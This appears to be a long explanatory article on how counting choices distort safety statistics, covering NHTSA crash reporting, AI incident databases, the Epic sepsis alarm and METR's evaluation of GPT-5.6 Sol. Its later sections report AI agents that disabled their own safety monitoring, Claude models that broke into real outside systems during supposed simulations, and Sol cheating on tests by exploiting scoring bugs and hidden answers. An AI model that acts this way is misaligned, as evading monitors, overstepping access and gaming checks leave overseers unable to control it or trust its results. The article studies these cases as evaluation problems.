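| Deadline for the most serious crashes | One day | Five days |
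| Companies with nothing to report that month | Had to file a report anyway | No report |

Suppose a manufacturer's cars have 100 reportable Level 2 crashes every month, and 20 of them are reportable only because a car needs towing. From July 2025, those 20 no longer have to be reported, so the monthly count drops to 80. A chart would show a 20 percent improvement, although the cars crash as often as before. ETSC's *US weakens crash reporting requirements for vehicles with Level 2 assisted driving* (2025), published within days of the announcement, predicted such a fall in reports.

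The drop may also differ between companies. A car's data connection detects an airbag deployment more reliably than a tow, so tow-aways probably made up a larger share of the reports from companies that rely on customers and insurance claims to learn of crashes. If so, removing tow-aways would raise Tesla's share of all reports without any change in how often its cars crash.

The new rule removes many cases in which another driver lightly bumps a stationary robotaxi. In most of the automated-vehicle crashes in the 2022 data, another vehicle hit the automated vehicle from behind. A robotaxi company's reported crash count could therefore fall sharply in mid-2025 for reasons unrelated to its software.

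An analyst can make the Level 2 series consistent over time by deleting the tow-away-only crashes from the older records, because those records note whether a car was towed and whether an airbag deployed. The same can't be done for minor robotaxi crashes, because the older reports don't give the cost of the damage. When commenters asked for changes in 2026, NHTSA kept the 30-second window partly because a different one would make new reports hard to compare with old ones.

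### An early warning or a scorecard

The White House's Office of Management and Budget must periodically approve the order because it imposes paperwork on companies. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published that May, requested approval for another three years and left the reporting rules unchanged. NHTSA had received 14 comments, several requesting changes. IIHS (2026) wanted NHTSA to have companies report their monthly mileage by location and to stop them from blacking out entire crash descriptions.

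NHTSA declined to require companies to report mileage. It called the order "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and said it was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. Requiring mileage would change the program's focus and add to the burden on companies, and investigators can ask for it when they need it. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to comment.

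Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected three weeks later, in a letter that Markey's office released on June 16. They argued that companies were advertising with safety statistics while the regulator lacked the data to check them, and that NHTSA "should close that gap, not accept it." They asked for mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, along with the data and methods behind any public safety claim by a company. They also wanted reports of non-crash incidents, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance.

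The senators also complained about secrecy. Companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. According to the letter, Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds these details. Without the description, researchers can't sort crashes by severity as the IIHS team did for robotaxis.

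NHTSA's position makes sense for an agency that looks for defects. One unusual crash can reveal a defect regardless of mileage, and officials said in 2022 that the first year of data had already helped them seek a recall and open investigations. Philip Koopman said in Streetsblog's *Fed. AV Crash Report Underscores How Little We Know About Robocar Safety* that NHTSA's people "find clusters of defects, which is different than being the scorekeeper."

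The argument about burden is weaker. NHTSA expects about 110 companies to spend a total of 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, at two hours per crash report. If a monthly mileage report from each company also took two hours, it would add 2,640 hours a year, or about 14 percent. Robotaxi operators already know their mileage. The burden would be greater for manufacturers whose cars don't transmit how far they have driven with Level 2 systems on, but those companies are also the most likely to be missing crashes.

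Uneven reporting also makes crash reports a weaker early warning of defects. If a defect affects cars that send no crash data, NHTSA will receive few reports and have less reason to investigate. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. The agency checks news stories, police reports and complaints for crashes that companies failed to report, but this helps most with crashes that attract attention.

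### Databases of AI incidents

Outside such special cases, nobody has a general duty to report what goes wrong with AI, so the best-known databases depend largely on the press. The AI Incident Database began in 2020 and is now run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a report, and editors check each submission and group all reports of the same event under one incident number. The OECD runs a monitor that works without submissions. Its software scans news articles, picks out those about AI causing harm or nearly doing so, and clusters the ones that seem to describe the same event.

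Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor has been recording several hundred incidents and hazards a month. The OECD's count is higher mostly because its software can go through far more articles than the database's volunteers can, and because it includes hazards that have not yet hurt anyone.

The rise of 55 percent in one year does not show that AI became more dangerous to use. If people used AI twice as much in 2025, incidents per use fell by 22 percent. News coverage of incidents could also have grown. An editor is more likely to run a story about a famous chatbot than about faulty software that screens job applicants, and the first deepfake scam of its kind gets more attention than later ones. Applicants rejected by such software may never find out why, which leaves journalists with nothing to report.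 The counts are useful for learning what kinds of harm occur, and each entry links to articles that readers can check, but the counts are a poor basis for ranking companies or years.

### When a developer looks harder

AI developers have recently begun to publish their own incidents. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents (models that carry out tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a command line), according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations.

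OpenAI's 19 cases and Anthropic's four can't be compared directly. OpenAI's include several kinds of misbehavior, while Anthropic's are all of one kind and leave out a separate incident that British government testers reported. The totals also depend on how many tasks the agents ran and how closely anyone read the logs, so they don't show that OpenAI's agents are almost five times as bad. A developer that never checked its logs would report zero cases, however its agents behaved.

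Some agent incidents also reduce the chance of finding others. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). If an agent switches off a monitor, its later actions are less likely to be logged. Such records are missing not at random, because the worst behavior may be the hardest to find.

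An invented example shows how far this can go. Two firms run agents, and firm A is the safer one:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks run | 10 million | 5 million |
| Incidents that happened | 20 | 30 |
| True rate per million tasks | 2 | 6 |
| Share found and reported | 90% | 20% |
| Incidents reported | 18 | 6 |
| Reported rate per million tasks | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Firm A reports three times as many incidents as firm B, although its true incident rate is a third of B's. Adjusting for exposure narrows the gap but doesn't correct the ranking. A is 4.5 times as likely as B to find and report an incident, which outweighs the threefold difference in true rates, so A's reported rate is still 1.5 times B's. B would have to find and report more than 30 percent of its incidents for the reported rates to rank the two firms correctly.

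The share of incidents that a firm finds is hard to measure from outside. At B's true rate, a reviewer who read 100,000 randomly chosen tasks would expect to find less than one incident. A more practical test is to plant known incidents in the logs and count how many the firm's monitors catch, although real incidents may be harder to spot.

A developer can disclose more misbehavior because its systems misbehave more or because it checks for misbehavior more diligently. The number of disclosures alone isn't enough to tell careless developers from diligent ones, and ranking developers by it would penalize those that look for problems.

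### Estimating what two registers missed

When two registers collect cases separately, researchers can estimate how many incidents both missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals, and epidemiologists use it on incomplete disease registers.

Suppose register A lists 120 incidents, register B lists 80, and 40 appear in both. Of B's 80 incidents, A caught 40, or half. If A catches half of all incidents, and it lists 120, there must be about 240 in total. The general formula is

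total ≈ (number in A × number in B) / number in both.

Together the registers list 160 different incidents, which leaves about 80 that neither of them has.

The calculation assumes that an incident in one register is no more likely than any other to be in the second. Press attention breaks this assumption by making newsworthy incidents more likely to appear in both. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, of which 100 are newsworthy and 900 are obscure, and each register independently records 80 percent of the newsworthy ones and 10 percent of the obscure ones. Each then lists 80 + 90 = 170 incidents, and 64 + 9 = 73 appear in both. The formula gives 170 × 170 / 73, or about 396, which is under half the true number. Applying the formula to each group separately would fix this, giving 100 newsworthy incidents and 900 obscure ones, but only if someone can tell which incidents belong in which group.

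The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend on the news, so an estimate of total incidents from their overlap would probably be much too low, though it could serve as a rough minimum. The estimate excludes incidents that could not enter either register, such as those that only a developer's logs would show. A third register with a different source, such as insurance claims, would let statisticians model the links between pairs of registers, but they would still have to make an assumption about the cases that all three miss.

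Missed matches push the estimate the other way. If ten of the 40 shared incidents in the first example were missed, the estimated total would rise from 240 to 320. This is a practical problem when comparing NHTSA's register with police records, because NHTSA protects privacy by withholding the last six digits of each car's identification number and giving only the month of the crash. The 2025 amendment also ended most double reporting, in which a carmaker and its software supplier each filed a report on the same crash. This saves work but removes an overlap that might have shown how many crashes each company was missing.

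### What the law requires

New laws on AI incidents, like NHTSA's order, require companies to report incidents but not the amount of use in which they occurred. The European Union's AI Act has two such requirements. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to tell national authorities about serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or major disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers usually have 15 days to report, and less for the most serious cases. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

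The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists what a developer should include in an incident report, from the chain of events to an analysis of the cause. The item closest to an exposure figure is a request for related patterns found in monitoring, such as aggregate data on near misses. Near misses are useful, but they add to the count of events and don't measure how much the model was used, which is needed to calculate a rate. The EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor performance after release, so some providers will have usage figures that an authority could request.

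California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These include a loss of control that injures or kills someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not have to include the number of users, tasks or tests.

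California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so here too a company that monitors less will have less to report. The state exempts individual reports from its public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized summary each year.

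## A hospital sepsis alarm scored before and after doctors had acted

Hospital software can log every prediction it makes, so evaluations of a medical alarm can avoid the gaps in incident registers. Evaluators still have to decide which hours of each patient's stay to count. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues found in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) that this decision can move the main accuracy figure for the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm that hundreds of US hospitals have used, from 0.87 (good) to 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing).

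Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records, built its sepsis prediction model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model uses logistic regression to turn vital signs, test results, medications and other entries in the record into a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculates every 15 or 20 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses, which was 6 at the University of Michigan's hospital.

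### What the accuracy figure means

The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. A perfect model gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. Evaluators usually give each hospital stay the highest score from the hours they count, because that score determines whether an alert went off.

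People often mistake the AUROC for the share of cases that a model catches. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, misreported the AUROC of 0.87 by saying that the model "identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases." At Michigan's threshold, the model flagged 79 percent of the patients with sepsis, and only 16 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

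### The developer's figures and the first large check

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the company identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would notice and when.

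*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), an early evaluation, found signs of a timing problem. It covered 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals, and one of its authors was an Epic employee. The model's AUROC was 0.73, against 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. But the model reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff had taken the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

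The best-known check, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), came two years later. It examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model triggered alerts in 6,971 stays (18 percent) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 percent). Of the 843 it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. Staff had treated the other 660 in time without needing the alarm.

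Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports Epic's reply that hospitals need to tune the model before using it and that Michigan's threshold was low, which suits a team that wants to flag more possible cases. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 67 percent of the cases. It would not have changed the AUROC of 0.63, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

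### Removing the hours after staff had acted

The 2021 study counted scores up to the moment a patient met the formal definition of sepsis. By then, many doctors had already begun treatment. Kamran and colleagues therefore also counted scores only up to the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis, from a period that includes the months of the 2021 study.

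| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUROC, 0.47, and its whole confidence interval (0.46 to 0.48) are below 0.5. Since 4.9 percent of stays involved sepsis, an alert before the first order gave almost no information about a patient's risk. The University of Michigan press release *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) described this as no better than a coin toss but left out the 0.47. Its lowest figure was 53 percent, from a test whose only cutoff was the blood culture.

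The researchers attribute this to the model's use of data that reflected doctors' existing suspicions of sepsis. In an invented example with six patients, patient A arrives with a fever and a score of 3. Two hours later, a doctor suspects sepsis, orders tests and starts antibiotics. Those entries raise the score to 9, and two hours after that, A meets the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluator who counts every score up to that point credits the model with an early warning, although the doctor acted before the score rose.

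| Highest score | Until the first order | Until the patient met the definition | Whole stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (sepsis) | 3 | 9 | 25 |
| B (sepsis) | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| C (sepsis) | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| D (no sepsis) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E (no sepsis) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| F (no sepsis) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Pairs in the right order | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| AUROC | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 6, the alarm catches all three sepsis cases over the whole stay. Before anyone has acted, it goes off only for F, who never develops sepsis.

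Among the real patients with sepsis, an order came before the patient met the formal definition in 85 percent of stays. Doctors elsewhere also tend to act early. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before onset as defined by Sepsis-3, which researchers often use.

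### Is the early window fair to the model?

Cutting off the data at the first order removes evidence of the doctors' suspicions, but also data that any model would need. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders in their records at that point, compared with 79 when they met the definition. The study also excluded patients who arrived with sepsis or whom staff treated before taking vital signs. Some of those cases were probably the easiest to recognize, although an alarm could have added little for them.

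Kamran and colleagues tested this objection with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. If the shortage of early data hurt both models equally, it explains about 60 percent of the Epic model's drop, which leaves about 40 percent for its reliance on what doctors did. That reliance, which the press release emphasized, is therefore only part of the explanation. Either way, neither model was much use in the early window.

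The 0.47 may also be too low because the researchers scored each stay by its maximum, and a longer stay has more chances to produce a high score. Patients with sepsis met the definition after a median of five hours, and their scores usually stopped counting even earlier. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, and all of those hours counted if nobody placed a relevant order. If every score were an independent random number, a patient with five hours of scores would have a higher maximum than one with 86 hours only 5 times in 91, for an AUROC of about 0.05. Real scores change slowly, so the distortion is much smaller, but a useless model could still have an AUROC somewhat below 0.5. The 0.47 is therefore not good evidence that the model ranks patients backwards. Staff still had to deal with the false alarms during those long stays.

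### When the alarm changes the outcome

An alarm that works can also distort the data used to judge it. Suppose it correctly flags ten patients, and early antibiotics keep four of them from meeting the definition of sepsis. Those four alerts then count as false alarms, so the alarm's measured precision is 60 percent even though all ten alerts were correct.

The opposite can happen under Sepsis-3, which counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if they get both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing from another cause, the patient can be counted as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, warn that this may have inflated the accuracy they found for a later version of the model, although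 sepsis rates at their hospitals did not change significantly after that version went live. The definition also leaves out patients with sepsis whom nobody treated, so missing them doesn't lower a model's measured accuracy. Hospitals can avoid the first two problems by running the model silently, with its scores hidden from staff, but untreated cases would still be left out.

A randomised trial avoids most of these difficulties because it compares patients' outcomes instead of scoring predictions. The Cleveland hospital system MetroHealth ran one from August to December 2019. *Epic's sepsis model used at 100+ hospitals has conflicting results*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that emergency patients received either usual care or usual care plus Epic's flag and a message to a pharmacist. According to MetroHealth, patients in the second group got antibiotics sooner and spent more days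 alive and out of hospital. This is the best evidence for the model, although the trial can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the message. An alarm that only repeats a doctor's suspicion can still help if it gets a pharmacist to prepare the drugs sooner. However, Kamran and colleagues cite other work that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

Comparisons of death rates before and after a hospital installs the alarm are weaker evidence. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, discuss one that found 44 percent lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital. They warn that staff watching for sepsis may have diagnosed milder cases, which would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if no patient's chance of survival improved.

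### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. In a 2025 evaluation in one emergency department, it had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues then tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and repeated the check that the original had failed. The last column of the table is a new calculation.

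| Health system | Median stay without sepsis | AUROC until definition met | AUROC until first order | Sepsis cases excluded | Cases flagged if excluded ones count as missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 17 hours | 0.82 | 0.80 | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon | 24 hours | 0.85 | 0.82 | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 5 hours | 0.90 | 0.89 | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 5 hours | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 48% |

Counting only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture lowers the new version's score by at most 0.03, so the new version doesn't depend on those orders the way the original seemed to. The original scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients up to the time they met the definition of sepsis, and the new version scored higher at every site.

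The excluded cases are patients who met the definition within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against using the model's scores for such patients. The researchers set each site's threshold so that the model flagged 60 percent of the remaining cases. If the excluded patients count as missed, that share falls to between 42 and 54 percent. Counting them as missed is debatable, because a prediction has little time to help someone who arrives with sepsis, but the alarm will still catch fewer than 60 percent of all a hospital's cases.

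The mix of patients also contributed to the high AUROCs. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts, 68 percent of which were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up 74 percent of the sepsis cases. The overall figure is higher because it includes many easy comparisons between a very sick patient and someone well enough to leave. This may be why the model did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours. The original model's AUROC of 0.62 at Michigan came from inpatients, so comparing it with the new version's 0.89 would exaggerate the improvement.

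Dutta and colleagues write that accuracy did not drop significantly when they counted only predictions from before doctors acted, though their results are less clear. Excluding predictions made after blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference under Sepsis-3, but they had dated its onset to the culture or the antibiotics, so there was little to exclude. Excluding predictions made after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. However, a measure of precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that this step also changed which patients remained in the analysis, so timing may not explain the whole drop.

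Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, raise a more basic objection to giving each stay one score. They studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score from the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest from the whole stay. The new version had an AUROC of 0.86 by this method, but an evaluator can choose those eight hours only after learning who developed sepsis and when. When the researchers instead checked at each hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24.

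Other hour-by-hour results are better. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 for predicting sepsis within eight hours, and Wong, Currey and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 for predicting it within 12 hours. Part of the gap may be due to training, because the Boston hospitals used the model without adapting it to their own patients. The Boston analysis also compared patients at the same hour after admission and averaged the results. Both sepsis and high scores are most common soon after arrival, so pooling all hours raises the model's result even if it can't distinguish the new arrivals who will develop sepsis from those who won't.

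When Tuttle and colleagues also simulated a common hospital practice, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. This figure may understate the model's performance, because a muted hour can count against the model even when the alert that caused the muting was correct.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 health care organizations still used the original.

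## One model's test score under three treatments of cheating

Testers of language models also have to decide which results to count, which is harder when a model cheats. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimated that Sol had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated. Sol ranks below Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 11.3 hours and above it at the two higher estimates. METR did not trust any of the three figures.

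### How the time horizon works

METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of the tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, so the horizon describes how difficult the tasks are. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon is not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do.

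The test used for Sol has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR typically had about four professionals attempt each task and took the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to unusually long ones. For the 29 percent of tasks without usable human times, it relied on an expert's estimate (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Each model attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail.

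METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that probability is one half. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. The curve then predicts that the model passes 82 percent of one-hour tasks and 37 percent of 30-hour tasks.

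### Why a few long tasks decide the result

Strong models pass nearly all the short tasks, so the point where the curve crosses 50 percent depends mostly on the long ones. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says METR had to guess the human times more often for long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

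Eight attempts at one task provide much less information than single attempts at eight different tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. If attempts were independent, a model would pass all or fail all of its attempts in about 60 percent of cases, but Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened in 83 percent.

When the curve is shallow, small differences in pass rate produce large differences in the horizon. With the slope for Opus 4.6, a model that passes 45 percent of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours, and one that passes 75 percent has a horizon of about 100 hours.

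Failures on short tasks can also raise a model's measured horizon. In a research note from March 2026, METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, although the altered results were strictly better. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve and push the 50 percent point further out, and there are no tasks beyond 30 hours to pull it back. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

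### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In some runs, Sol obtained hidden information about the expected answer or the scoring method. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software setup.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find runs that involve cheating, and several people review each flagged run before settling its score. METR calculated Sol's horizon in three ways. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

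| Flagged runs | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval | Sol's rank against Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given | Above |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, so Sol's 11.3 hours is the figure to compare with other models' scores. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* therefore places Sol about level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. But the intervals for Sol and Mythos overlap so much that their order is uncertain even under this treatment. Comparing Sol's 71 or 270 hours with Mythos's 16 would be unfair unless METR also recalculated the Mythos figure, treating any flagged runs the same way.

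The intervals don't include the uncertainty about cheating. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. This shows how much the result depends on which tasks are in the test, but every resample uses the same rule for flagged runs. The interval of 5 to 40 hours therefore leaves out the 71 hours that METR got from the same data with a different rule.

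### What discarding assumes

Discarding the flagged runs is not a neutral compromise between counting them as failures and counting them as successes, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It passes 45 honestly, fails 15 honestly and cheats in 40. The horizons below use the slope for Opus 4.6.

| Flagged attempts | Passes | Success rate | 50% horizon |
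|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 45 of 100 | 45% | 11 hours |
| Discarded | 45 of 60 | 75% | 100 hours |
| Count as successes | 85 of 100 | 85% | 290 hours |

Discarding the flagged attempts to estimate how well the model would do without cheating assumes that it would also have passed 75 percent of those attempts honestly. This is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it can't find an honest solution. If it would have passed only 10 of the 40 honestly, its success rate would be 55 percent and its horizon about 22 hours. The honest results of the flagged attempts would then be missing not at random.

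Discarding attempts that involved cheating can also remove whole tasks, because no data remains for a task if the model cheats in every attempt. METR reports that this happened to several informative long tasks in Sol's evaluation. The test had few of those to begin with, and the ones that remained were those on which Sol had at least sometimes not been caught cheating. Standardisation can't correct for this because it needs some results from each kind of task. The upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work, while the longest task in the test takes less than 30 hours.

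### Which treatment suits which question

Counting flagged runs as failures measures how much work a model completes within the rules. This suits a company that wants software that works rather than software that only passes its tests. It also prevents a model from raising its score by cheating, as long as the testers notice.

However, this treatment can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. A model that cheated on every task would have no measurable horizon, no matter how capable it was. This is a serious drawback when the score informs a safety decision. METR was asking, among other things, whether Sol could fully automate AI research, and underestimating a model's ability to do that is more dangerous than overestimating it.

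Counting flagged runs as successes measures how often a model gets a passing mark by any means. Those runs are relevant to anyone worried about what a model might do to reach a goal. But finding a flaw in the scoring of a 20-hour task may take a skilled person much less than 20 hours, so a success no longer shows that the model can do 20 hours of work.

Fixing the flaws in the tasks and running them again would be a better way to find out what a model can do without cheating. HEPToolBench did something similar when it repeated calls that had failed because of server errors. METR believes that the prompts and exact task wording affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might reduce cheating. Either change takes time, and the new results would not be strictly comparable with those of models that took the old version.

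Cheating in a test also doesn't show how often a model breaks rules in ordinary work. Transformer reports that OpenAI checked its own employees' coding tasks and found that in about 1 in 400, Sol did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. That rate is higher than the one for Sol's predecessor, but it covers different behavior and tasks from METR's test.

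METR trusted none of its three figures because they depended so heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Missed cheating counts as success under all three treatments, so a model that cheated more subtly would get a higher score. The 270-hour figure is also far outside the range the tasks cover. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared under a confidentiality agreement, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. This judgement is reasonable, but OpenAI supplied part of the evidence, and a trend is a weak guide to whether one model is an exception.

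### Leaving out the public tasks

METR also recalculated the horizons without the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the total, because a model could have seen them in training. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models, the change was within 5 to 10 percent, up for some and down for others.

Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research. On four of them, Opus 4.6 passed 86 to 100 percent of its attempts, while the previous model, Opus 4.5, had passed 0 to 50 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks that require a model to improve a measurable result as far as it can. METR therefore suspects that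 the high scores were legitimate and that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can matter.

Excluding the public tasks also changes the mix of tasks, because it removes all of RE-Bench. The 40 percent drop could therefore reflect leaked tasks, the loss of a type of work that suits Opus 4.6, or both. With all tasks included, Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is close to Sol's 11.3. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6 falls to 7.2 hours, which would put it well behind Sol unless Sol's horizon also shrank.

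The same exclusion led to a larger error in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, where an outside contributor who had written one of the tasks recalculated METR's forecast of when models would handle month-long tasks. The forecast moved from before 2030 with all tasks to 2039 with only the fully private ones. One of METR's researchers replied that the filter had also removed every task under a minute. Models from before 2023 failed all the remaining tasks, so the trend was based on about two years of models instead of six. After restoring the short tasks, which METR had also kept private, the contributor got mid-2030, about half a year later than with the full set.

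### Human attempts that failed

METR also leaves out human attempts that failed. Suppose five professionals try a task. Three finish it, in 3, 4 and 6 hours, and two stop after 8 hours without finishing. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the three successful times, 4.2 hours, as the task's length. But the other two would have needed more than 8 hours each. Even if they had finished at exactly 8 hours, the geometric mean of all five times would be 5.4 hours, or 30 percent longer.

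In a later METR post, one of the original paper's main authors explained the choice. The professionals often failed for reasons mostly unrelated to the task, so a failure after 8 hours is not good evidence that the task takes longer than that. The author acknowledged that survival analysis, which treats a failed attempt as a minimum time, would make the estimated task lengths longer. The task contributor was more critical, because METR let people drop tasks they were making no progress on and mostly stopped them at around 8 hours. A task that takes anywhere from 1 to 100 hours could then be assigned about the same length as one that takes 1 to 10.

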